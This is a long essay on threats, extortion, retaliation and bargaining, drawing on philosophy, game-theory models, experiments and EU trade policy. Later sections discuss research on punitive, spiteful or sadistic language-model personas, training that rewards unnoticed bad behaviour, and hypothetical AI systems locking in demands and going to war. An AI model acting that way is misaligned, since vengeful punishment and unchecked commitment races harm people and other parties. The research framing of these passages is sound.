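McMahan writes in *Deterrence and Deontology* that the most widely accepted moral argument against nuclear deterrence is probably that intending to retaliate is itself wrong, though he rejects this argument. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a version in which no truly moral agent could understand what retaliation involves and still be ready to carry it out. Kavka agrees that a good agent couldn't, but thinks this is a reason for the agent to become less good, while the objectors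 think it is a reason to give up deterrence. They disagree about whether preserving one's own virtue can matter more than preventing a catastrophe.

The philosopher David Gauthier instead argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis sided with Kavka against Gauthier in *Devil's Bargains*. One difficulty for Gauthier's view is that the disposition to retaliate is useful before an attack, but it is better not to have it afterwards.

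Kavka also considered the objection that bluffing would work better than self-corruption. He replied that a defender can bluff while trying to acquire the real intention. If the catastrophe is bad enough, even a small improvement in the odds would justify the attempt.

Other philosophers have tried to justify the threat or the punishment more directly. Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, holds that a commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would ordinarily be impermissible. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, defends some deterrent violence on the same grounds as self-defence. He starts from cases where a wrongdoer forces someone to choose between harming the wrongdoer and suffering harm. His argument could justify Bob in harming Alice, but it is much harder to apply to the civilians in Kavka's example, who haven't forced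 anyone to choose.

Most responses to extortion don't raise Kavka's moral problem, because a fair punishment that falls only on the extorter isn't wrong to carry out. Bob still has to persuade Alice that he would pay $1,000 to punish her.

### When the culprit is uncertain

In 1998, while the US was preparing for possible action against Iraq, the Defense Department discovered that hackers were taking sensitive data from military networks. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

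*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to illustrate one kind of error that can occur in its model of deterrence. The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees only a signal, which represents evidence such as a server's location or the style of the code. The signal may fail to show a real attack, indicate an attack that never happened, or point to the wrong party.

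The defender gets a benefit y from retaliating, but loses 1 if it hits an innocent party. It therefore retaliates against a suspect when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 1/4, it has to be more than 75% sure.

Deterring one attacker also depends on what the others do. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after each alarm and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, taking advantage of North Korea's reputation for hacking.

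Extorters are easier to identify than saboteurs in one respect, because they have to contact the victim to get paid. But the police can't work out whom to arrest from a name like Rhysida alone.

### How better detection can weaken deterrence

In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks but never mistakes one for a Saudi attack. It retaliates against whichever country the evidence points to, which deters some attacks. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%.

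Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. If neither country changed its behaviour, an attack that looked Saudi would be Saudi only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli falls from 76% to 62%. Iran therefore stops retaliating for attacks that look Israeli as well, and both countries end up attacking whenever they can.

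More certainty can also backfire when there is only one suspect. In another example, the US retaliates two thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks in a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, the US always retaliates. When they don't, the apparent attack is more likely to be a false alarm than before, so the US retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea now attacks in a third of its opportunities.

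Other improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms, or detecting more attacks when the defender can tell who made them. Better evidence can hurt the defender only if attackers know, at least roughly, how it has changed.

A defender does better still if it can commit to a policy beforehand, for instance through a military doctrine that penalises commanders who depart from it. It should commit to retaliating after some alarms more often than it would want to at the time, which makes all the attackers attack less. But as attacks become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, so after ambiguous alarms the defender may do best to retaliate less often than it would without a commitment.

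Baliga and colleagues also find that extra retaliation deters more when the attacks are easy to attribute, or when the attacker is nearly undecided about attacking. The most aggressive attackers therefore aren't necessarily the ones to concentrate on.

### Experiments on punishing extorters

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to a player who systematically takes more than an equal share. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, without knowing what kind of opponent they had. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the other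 got nothing.

Some students faced extortionate programs, which cooperated often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the student but earned more than the student did. The most extortionate program never cooperated after the student defected, and cooperated only 69% of the time after both had cooperated. A student who always cooperated with it could expect about 19 cents a round, while the program would get about 37. The other students faced generous programs, which gave them similar incentives to cooperate but didn't earn more than the students did.

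Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. As a result, the most extortionate program earned 19 cents a round, compared with about 24 cents for the generous programs. If a student cooperated with that program 10% less often, it lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion didn't cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of the other students.

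In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying its length and whether the students knew they were playing against a program. When the students knew this and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 2.94 points a round and generosity earned 2.26. When they didn't know, generosity earned more, even over 500 rounds. People seem much less willing to give up points to punish an opponent they know is a program than one they think might be a person.

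The programs had fixed strategies, so these experiments couldn't show whether punishment changes an extorter's behaviour. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), people played each other for 49 rounds. In one version, a randomly chosen member of each pair could earn a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead. Ten of the 18 chosen players did so. Their partners often punished them by defecting, but the players whom the researchers classed as extorters didn't become more cooperative as the game went on.

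Extortion was profitable in that experiment only because of the bonus. In the threshold formula, the bonus raises g, and the partners' punishment was too small to offset it. A ransomware group that gains a reputation from each successful attack may be similarly hard to discourage.

Power also matters. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have their partners replaced. Those who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, the others averaged 22.1, and the extorters' partners averaged only 16.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium). In other games, attempts at extortion led cooperation to break down.

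### What punishers earn

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In some games, players could also pay one unit to make the other player lose four. Adding this option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended to punish the least.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that this doesn't show that punishment is a bad policy in general. Players had to choose between punishing and cooperating, whereas in most experiments they punish after seeing what others did. They also played in pairs, where a player can already respond to defection by defecting. In a larger group, defecting hurts everyone, while punishment can target the person responsible. When one extorter has many victims, their situation is more like the larger group's, because one victim's retaliation can protect the others.

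In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) studied what happened when stronger players punished weaker ones and when weaker players punished stronger ones. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well didn't make them more likely to cooperate, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

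In all these experiments, people punished others for taking too much or failing to cooperate, and nobody made a demand backed by a threat. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people's willingness to punish than about how well punishment deters threats.

Evidence from real reprisals is also hard to interpret. Brophy-Baermann and Conybeare (1994), in *Retaliating against Terrorism*, studied how the number of terrorist attacks on Israel changed after Israeli reprisals. They expected terrorists to take the usual level of retaliation into account, so only an unexpectedly harsh reprisal would reduce attacks, and only until terrorists adjusted their expectations. Their results were consistent with this, and they found no lasting reduction in attacks.

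The reprisals may still have deterred some attacks. In the threshold formula, r already includes the expected punishment. Terrorists who attack anyway have decided that the attack is worth the punishment, so carrying out the usual reprisal gives them no new reason to stop. Others may have held back because they expected a reprisal but, as with Berlin's refusal to pay, there is no record of the attacks that never happened.

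### Europe's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has had a law on retaliating against economic threats since the end of 2023. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument applies when another country uses trade or investment measures to pressure the EU or a member state into changing policy. Possible responses include tariffs, restrictions on investment and exclusion from public contracts. The EU doesn't have to retaliate, and any response must be proportionate and can't exceed the damage that the coercion causes.

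The Commission first decides whether to examine a case. The member states then vote on whether coercion is taking place, which requires a qualified majority that includes at least 15 of the 27. The EU tries to negotiate before it retaliates. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* argues that this process lets fears about eventual retaliation block a finding of coercion, even though the finding doesn't penalize the other country.

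GTPO, a trade policy research group, counted 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU states since 2016. The broadest involved seven states, and 12 states don't appear in the data. In every case, therefore, a response would have needed support from states that the pressure barely affected, and it might have exposed them to retaliation.

The Chinese article *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国* (October 2026) reports that the EU had never used the instrument. The following month, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, still saw getting member states to agree to deploy it as the main obstacle. A deterrent can work without being used, but it is hard to tell whether this one has discouraged anyone. The 27 episodes don't show whether it has, because the count starts more than seven years before the instrument existed.

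Retaliation limited to the damage suffered can still be large enough to deter threats. If Alice does $10,000 of damage to get $1,000, a proportionate punishment could cost her ten times what she stands to gain. But if she thinks there is only a one in twenty chance that Bob will agree to use it, the expected punishment is $500, which is too little to deter her if he always pays the $1,000.

GTPO proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion is taking place, while member states keep control over the response. This would remove an early obstacle. But once the damage had begun, when the costs of retaliating would be most obvious, member states would still have to decide whether to retaliate.

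Proportionality can also weaken deterrence by making mild responses available. In Baliga and colleagues' model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it, because a defender unsure who attacked may use the weaker weapon instead of the stronger one. However, the model doesn't let the attacker strike back.

### Escalation

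In November 2026 China threatened to retaliate over a trade tool that the EU was still considering, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). If both sides vow to retaliate when punished, each has a reason to make its vow harsher, and if deterrence fails, a series of reprisals follows.

Even a single round of retaliation adds to the damage. When Alice carries out her threat, she and Bob lose a total of $10,500. If Bob retaliates, the total rises to $13,500. A policy of retaliating therefore reduces the total damage only if it prevents more than about 22% of the threats that people like Alice would otherwise carry out. If Alice strikes back and causes another $3,500 of losses, the policy must prevent more than about 38%.

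Retaliation is riskier when a country blames the wrong attacker, because it may provoke a party that had nothing to do with the original dispute. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn that such mistakes could lead to a catastrophic conflict if a country responds forcefully to every cyberattack. They recommend acting aggressively when the evidence is good and accepting that some attacks will go unanswered.

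Even a plain refusal may provoke a reprisal if people mistake it for punishment, so it helps to make the difference clear, as the passage in *planecrash* does.

### Punitiveness in language models

Someone who enjoys punishing others doesn't have Bob's credibility problem. They will want to retaliate when the time comes, which makes their vow a warning in Schelling's sense. But they may also punish honest mistakes or keep punishing after it has stopped deterring anyone.

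The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, investigates malicious traits in language models, including punitiveness, spitefulness and sadism. Taylor explains in *Measurement Research Agenda* that the charity's main concern is that AI systems in conflict with each other might deliberately create suffering. A system that values punishment for its own sake could do this even when it gains nothing from it.

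The Center on Long-Term Risk studies these traits as parts of "personas", groups of traits that tend to occur together in a model. *A case for model persona research* argues that personas may help explain how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. If training rewards bad behaviour that the developers fail to notice, it could bring out a malicious persona that affects the model's behaviour much more widely.

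Removing every tendency to punish could leave AI systems easy to exploit. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, the Center's researchers therefore propose looking for punishment policies that let an AI system deter others without reinforcing vengefulness.

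## Whether rejecting an unfair demand is itself a threat

Anyone who follows a policy on threats has to recognise a threat. In July 2026 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people have often discussed probabilistic concession, pointed out that two principles popular there conflict in the ultimatum game: rejecting any offer below $5 out of $10, and never giving in to threats.

Suppose the proposer plans to keep $9 and offer $1. She only wants more money and isn't trying to hurt the responder. The responder then vows to reject anything below $5. Rejecting $1 would cost him a dollar, and he makes the vow only because he expects it to change her offer. That is what Schelling meant by a threat, so a proposer who never gives in to threats should ignore it and offer $1 anyway, which leaves both with nothing if he keeps his word.

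Some people on the forum agreed that the vow is a threat and argued that threats are sometimes justified. Others replied that if every refusal counts as a threat, the only choices are to give in or to threaten. Even a vow to ignore all threats would then be a threat, because keeping it means accepting a loss to influence other people.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski discusses a similar problem in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026). The law professor Robert Hale argued in 1923 that private property is coercive, because the state helps owners exclude everyone else. Zwolinski objects that by the same logic, someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it.

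### Four tests

People have proposed at least four ways to tell threats from other conditional statements:

- **Default:** a threat is a plan to leave the other party worse off than they would otherwise have been, for instance if the two had never dealt with each other.
- **Influence:** a threat is a plan to do something that would be against the speaker's interests if it influenced nobody.
- **Fairness:** a threat is an attempt to get more than a fair share.
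- **Legitimacy:** a threat is a plan to do something that society doesn't allow.

The table shows which announcements count as threats under each test.

| Announcement | Default | Influence | Fairness | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A responder will reject anything below $5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| A responder will reject anything below $9 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mugger will shoot a victim who doesn't pay | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
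| A lender will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying | No | Usually not | Not if the loan was fair | No |
| A target will punish anyone who threatens it | Yes | Usually | No | Depends on the punishment |

Only the fairness test separates the responder who insists on $5 from the one who insists on $9.

### Choosing the default

Almost any plausible default makes the mugging a threat, but the ultimatum game is less clear. If the default is that the two players never meet, a rejection leaves the proposer no worse off, but if the default is that the responder makes no vow, it leaves the proposer $9 worse off.

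The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any conditional proposal can be a threat or an offer, depending on the baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, but saw that this is ambiguous. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

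Another philosopher, Michael Gorr, wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. But on that view, a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be threatening them, since most people would prefer free electricity. A borrower who would like to keep the house without paying could also say that the lender is threatening them.

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) questions whether the default should matter. By the time a target has to decide, the threatener has already made the demand, so the default can no longer happen. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be a name for how it feels when the mind recommends not cooperating for reasons it can't explain. If so, the advice not to respond to blackmail leaves the hardest part, deciding what counts as blackmail, to intuition. One commenter mentions firefighters' strikes, in which the city and the union each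 accuse the other of endangering the public.

A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* suggests a more factual approach, which is to use whatever really happens when negotiations fail. But nobody finds out what would have happened in the conflicts that people avoid.

### Acts that would make sense anyway

The influence test is Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. Suppose a robber has broken into a house where the neighbours would hear a gunshot. She would rather leave than shoot the owner, so telling him that she'll shoot is a threat. A second robber could escape more easily if she killed him, so she is only giving him a warning when she says the same thing. A reputation for refusing would help the owner only against the first robber, though it seems odd that the more dangerous one isn't making a threat. The second robber must also make a believable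 promise not to shoot him after he pays.

The two cases also differ in whether the owner benefits from being able to understand the robber. If the first robber knew that he couldn't understand her, she would have no reason to commit herself to shooting him. The second would still shoot him, so he is better off if he can understand the warning and pay.

When a lender says it will repossess a house, that is usually a warning, because the lender would rather sell the house than go without payments. But if repossessing and selling the house costs more than it brings in, the lender may do it only to keep other borrowers paying. The lender's statement is then a threat under this test, although the borrower may notice no difference.

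The test is also easy to manipulate, because people can change what they want before they make a demand. Schelling notes that announcing a commitment one has already made is in effect a warning. A responder could train himself to hate unfair offers so much that he would rather get nothing than accept $1. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* points out that people who make threats also have a reason to become a little sadistic, so that their threats look like offers.

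The same commenter proposed asking what the other party would do if they thought the target didn't respond to incentives. Suppose someone demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. If they would have rescued the child anyway, they are extorting money, but if they would have walked past, they are selling a service. Others objected that it is unclear what someone who doesn't respond to incentives would be like.

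A related proposal is that a demand is extortion if its target would benefit from a reputation for refusing it. This test sensibly counts mugging as extortion, since people known to ignore muggers may get mugged less often, but not repossession, since people known to ignore repossession notices can't get a mortgage. In the ultimatum game, however, the test implies that each player is extorting the other, because the proposer would benefit from a reputation for ignoring vows to reject low offers, and the responder would benefit from a reputation for rejecting such offers.

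### Fairness and legitimacy

Appealing to fairness settles the original puzzle the way most people would want. The responder may insist on $5 but not on $9, and the proposer should give in to the first demand and resist the second. But the numbers in a game don't determine what is fair. If two people are dividing apples, one might claim a larger share because each apple is worth twice as much to him, or because he is hungrier. The other might reply that the first should get less because he weighs more. To decide, they need some idea of fairness from outside the game.

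Armstrong adds that people can extort fair treatment. He writes that, depending on the default, many boycotts during the American civil rights movement would count as extortion. The fairness test therefore works better for identifying which demands deserve a concession than for identifying threats.

Alan Wertheimer, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia treats as the starting point for current research on coercion, uses a version of the legitimacy test. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually because the other party would violate their rights. It coerces them only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. Under this test, the mugger makes a threat and the lender doesn't. But a responder has the right to turn down any offer, even $8, so insisting on $9 isn't a threat under this test unless society also has a norm about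 how to split money.

Courts also have trouble making this distinction. The legal scholar Elhauge describes two cases about conditions imposed by the US government, including a threat to withdraw Medicaid funding. The Supreme Court admitted that it couldn't say what separates constitutional conditions from unconstitutional ones, but was confident that those in both cases were unconstitutional.

### The boulder objection

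Mikhail Samin, who recommends probabilistic concession, advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like a person who makes the same demand. He reasoned that people will have fewer stones thrown at them if they look only at what the other side does and ignore what is going on inside it.

A critic replied that drivers swerve for a rolling boulder, and for an animal too stupid to think about how drivers will react. If people give way to whatever they can't influence, a threatener has a reason to make itself impossible to influence, either by binding itself irrevocably or by sending someone with no authority to negotiate. Another commenter compared this to companies whose customer service staff can't agree to what an angry customer wants.

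Samin answered that drivers should swerve for a boulder unless somebody rolled it down the hill, or turned themselves into a boulder, because they expected some drivers to swerve. This applies even if that person never thought about this driver in particular. If a threatener sends a messenger, the target should respond to the threatener's decision to send one. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to distinguish a robot programmed to demand $9 from a field that yields little grain.

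The law distinguishes people from natural forces for a similar reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if courts are lenient towards people who harm others under coercion, giving in becomes more reasonable and coercion more effective. Leniency towards people who cause harm to escape a storm does not make storms more likely.

Samin's answer assumes that the target can tell where the boulder came from. Suppose Alice can disguise her button as a faulty machine that will destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he pays $1,000 for a repair, and the repair fee secretly goes to her. Bob always pays for what look like real repairs, and pays with probability q when he recognises a threat. If her disguise works with probability s, he pays her with an overall probability of

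s + (1 − s)q

To deter her, Bob has to keep her overall chance of being paid below her threshold q*, which is one third. If the disguise works one time in five, he can pay in response to just under one in six of the threats he recognises. If it works more than a third of the time, he can't deter her even by refusing every threat he recognises. He would also have to turn down some apparent repairs, including real ones, and would sometimes lose $10,000 to a fault that nobody caused on purpose. For an extorter with a q* of 9%, a disguise that works one time in ten is enough to make the threat worthwhile.

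The answer also assumes that people make themselves unable to swerve because they expect someone else to swerve. A fanatic who would have made the same commitment anyway is an unresponsive threatener, and refusing to swerve for him only causes a crash. Even where the assumption holds, a threatener can apply Samin's reasoning to the target and refuse to swerve for anyone who made such a commitment to deter threats, and then the two collide.

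### What the three policies can do without a neutral line

A target who follows strict refusal has to decide whether each demand is a threat, and the policy does nothing to limit the harm from a mistake. If the responder insists on $5 and the proposer considers this a threat and refuses, both get nothing. Partial concession reduces the loss from such disagreements.

Suppose the proposer sincerely thinks a fair split is $6 for her and $4 for the responder, while he thinks an even split is fair. Under probabilistic concession, he accepts $4 with a probability just under 5/6. She treats his insistence on $5 as a threat, so she offers him $5 slightly less than 40% of the time and $4 otherwise. They reach a deal about 90% of the time. She averages just under $5 and he averages just under $4, so each gets slightly less than the other considers fair for them. Neither gains by being stubborn, even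 though they disagree about who is making the threat.

The policy still needs a baseline, n, which is the amount the threatener would get without making a threat. For an offer of $1, g is $9. If the proposer's baseline is her fair share of $5, the responder can accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time. If her baseline is the $9 she would get from a responder who accepts anything, q* is 1, and the policy allows the responder to always accept $1.

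Graded concession only requires comparing an outcome with the fair share, so no one has to identify threats. In the same disagreement, if the players can leave some of the money unclaimed, Armstrong's variant gives the proposer $5 and the responder $4 for certain. With a penalty rate of 1/2 on both sides, they get $4 and $3. But a target that sets its own fair share too high will refuse reasonable terms and regard the other side as greedy.

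Whether a response counts as a threat matters most for retaliation. A vow to punish threateners is usually a threat under both the default test and the influence test, so a threatener who never gives in to threats would ignore it. Carrying out the punishment would then leave the target worse off without deterring anyone.

Criminal law raises the same issue. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives criminal prosecution as an example of a "legitimate" threat that is hard to distinguish from extortion. Samin argues that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on sufficiently smart people. A commenter disagrees, arguing that the state benefits from making an example of offenders and so will punish them anyway. If that is correct, a state that regularly punishes crime is giving a warning, and even people who ignore all threats should heed it.

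Retaliating against something that wasn't a threat can also deter behaviour that the target wants. If borrowers routinely wrecked houses before lenders could repossess them, lenders would have less reason to repossess, but also less reason to offer mortgages.

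## Commitments made before either side sees the other's policy

Alice leaves Bob alone if she knows that he pays less than a third of the time. But if she commits to pressing her button unless he pays, and does so before learning anything about him, his policy cannot deter her and only affects how often she presses it. Strict refusal, graded concession and retaliation all deter only threateners who adjust to them.

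Some threateners don't care what the target will do. Others could find out the target's policy but choose not to, because a policy can't deter someone who commits without knowing about it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how, if people tend to give way to commitments they have heard about, each has a reason to commit before hearing about anyone else's, and two drivers playing chicken may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. They would also crash if one threw out the wheel on Monday and the other, who hadn't heard, did the same on Tuesday, so what each driver knows matters more than who acts first.

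### Two ways for a fair demand to be enough

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers what he calls the Fair Policy: committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He was writing about future AI systems, which may be able to bind themselves much more firmly than people can. He argues that even if everyone who makes a fair demand has the same split in mind, the policy solves the problem only if nearly everyone capable of high-stakes bargaining adopts it, or if those who don't will look at the target's policy and choose their best response to it.

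He doubts that nearly everyone will adopt it. If the parties have to commit before they can talk, they would need to arrive at the same policy separately. Two people who think almost identically might manage this, since each could treat their own choice as a good guide to the other's. But the parties may have to commit before they become very good at reasoning. Even if they accept the same theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other and calculate using different shortcuts.

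Competition won't necessarily remove these differences, because how well a bargaining strategy works depends on the opponents. A negotiator whose opponents usually gave in learns to ask for more than one whose opponents usually walked out. Both have learned the right lesson from their own experience, but they may clash when they meet.

DiGiovanni also doubts the other condition. The target doesn't choose its policy in response to the threatener's, because doing so would make it easy to exploit. It therefore can't be very confident that the threatener will respond to the target's policy.

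### The same reasoning on both sides

Suppose Bob fixes his policy whatever Alice does, because he thinks adjusting to her commitments would give her a reason to make them. Alice reasons the same way about his refusals, so she fixes her demand whatever he does. Each is trying to influence someone who has decided not to be influenced. If both stick to their decisions, she presses her button every time he refuses.

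DiGiovanni claims only that a target can't assume nobody will reason like this, not that everyone will. A commenter objected that a threatener might read the target's source code, see that it will turn down a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that, by the same argument, a target might read the threatener's code, see that it won't back down, and give in.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni supposes that Alice and Bob each choose a computer program to bargain for them. Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice could write her program to demand more if he looked, because people who look first are more likely to give way. Bob may then prefer to choose without looking, even though this risks a clash.

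Alternatively, Bob could choose without looking but have his program lower its demand if the two demands are incompatible. Alice can add a clause against that too. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and because verifying a commitment takes time, neither learns of the other's until both are in place. They could make the commitments revocable in case of a clash, but each may fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

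A target might also cut itself off from news of the other side's commitments, to try to show that committing against it is pointless. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Alice does this while she works out how to commit to a more sophisticated policy, so that Bob gains nothing by locking in a high demand before she finishes. The risk is that Bob does the same.

Two parties can end up in conflict even if neither wants more than its fair share. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses a rival standard, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

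Suppose two people are dividing $100, but the second can't use more than $50. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is about $67 for the first person and $33 for the second. If the first person uses this standard and the second uses Nash's, each sees the other as a bully. They would do much better with partial concession than with a vow to punish, since the second person could accept $33 almost three quarters of the time without rewarding the higher demand.

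### Chicken without looking

In the earlier game of chicken with a severe crash, a target who swerved 97% of the time made committing slightly worse for the other driver than agreeing to a coin toss, which was worth 2 to each. This policy deters a driver who knows about it before committing. If both drivers have to choose at the same moment, without seeing or talking to each other, they can't arrange a toss, and each has to guess what the other will do.

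The table shows what a driver averages with each policy.

| Driver's policy | Other always goes straight | Other swerves 97% of the time | Other always swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Swerve 97% of the time | −3.97 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Always go straight | −100 | 1.85 | 5 |

Against a driver committed to going straight, someone who swerves 97% of the time crashes in 3% of encounters. That is far better than always going straight, but about 3 percentage points worse than always swerving. The added risk of a crash is meant to deter other drivers from committing to go straight, but it has no deterrent effect on a driver who committed without considering the other's policy.

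Two drivers who each swerve 97% of the time crash only about once in 1,100 encounters. But they nearly always both swerve, so each gets an average payoff of 0.03, compared with 2 if a coin toss decided which of them swerved.

The middle column shows a more serious problem. Against someone who swerves 97% of the time, the best choice is to go straight. The 97% figure was low enough to deter a driver who could get 2 from a coin toss, but without the toss the only alternative is to swerve. If the other driver swerves with probability p, going straight is better when

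5p − 100(1 − p) > −(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 99/104, or about 95.2%. Someone who wants to deter a driver in this version of the game therefore has to swerve less often than that, and the driver has to know it.

If each driver believes there is a 97% chance that the other will swerve, both go straight, expecting an average payoff of 1.85, and each gets −100. Almost any agreement would have been better for both, but going straight looked worthwhile to each beforehand. DiGiovanni notes that the two sides may start with different beliefs about each other, so it's possible that neither expects the other to go straight. He thinks aggressive demands are usually riskier than fair ones and doesn't expect them to be the norm. The danger comes from parties that don't mind conflict much or are unusually sure that others will back down.

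### Friendly and Clippy

Graded concession seems to avoid these crashes because two sides with incompatible demands settle for a reduced bargain instead. But one side may refuse to take part.

DiGiovanni's example has two AI systems, Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is very confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, and a fight would do Clippy little harm anyway. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict has been ruled out, so it may demand more. Clippy therefore refuses to take part.

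This can happen even though the procedure makes every clash less harmful. Suppose the two are dividing $100 and Clippy demands $70. Clippy thinks Friendly will give in 90% of the time and that a fight would leave Clippy with nothing, so it expects $63. Under the procedure, a clash would end in a reduced bargain that gives Clippy $40. If Friendly still gave in 90% of the time, Clippy would average $67. But Friendly may hold out more often because it has less to fear from a clash. If it gives in less than about 77% of the time, Clippy is better off without the procedure.

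DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but points out that this needs a separate argument. The natural fix is for Friendly to commit to demanding no more if Clippy takes part than if it doesn't. This commitment is hard to prove, because Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose, after a period in which many other things could have influenced Friendly's decision. The fix could also fail if Friendly takes a refusal as a sign of toughness and lowers its demand, since Clippy would again have a reason to refuse.

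The Center on Long-Term Risk now calls a version of this condition "participation independence", meaning that a party makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. Its researchers haven't settled whether that is enough. Suppose Friendly demands 60% because it expects Clippy to join, and sticks to that whatever Clippy does. This satisfies the condition, even if Friendly would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that Clippy would stay out. Some researchers want a further condition to rule this out, though the argument for it is less clear, according to the agenda.

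### Demands that the target can't see clearly

A target may also have trouble seeing what the other side is demanding. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) studies cases where one party takes something and the other decides whether to fight after seeing only imperfect evidence of how much was taken. For example, a factory decides how much to pollute, and a regulator decides whether to shut it down based on a few unreliable readings.

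In the basic model, a claimant claims a share x of a pie of size 1. If the responder accepts, it gets 1 − x, and if it rejects, both get nothing. The claimant can set x above 1, in which case accepting leaves the responder worse off than rejecting. Both sides know each other's preferences, but the responder sees only a noisy reading of x.

Some claims must then end in rejection. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than the whole pie, and the responder would do better by rejecting. The claimant can't settle on taking slightly less than the whole pie either. A responder that expected this would accept even after a bad reading, attributing the reading to noise, so the claimant could safely take more.

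There are always equilibria in which the responder rejects everything. In any equilibrium with some agreement, the claimant takes the whole pie and the responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. In the equilibrium with the most agreement, the responder accepts only if the reading is below a cutoff.

The cutoff has to be strict enough to stop the claimant from claiming more. Claiming slightly more is worth the extra amount times the probability of acceptance, but it also makes acceptance less likely. At the cutoff, these two effects cancel out. With noisier readings, the responder is less likely to notice a slightly larger claim, so claiming more reduces the chance of acceptance by less. The responder has to make up for this by accepting less often, which also lowers the expected gain from claiming more.

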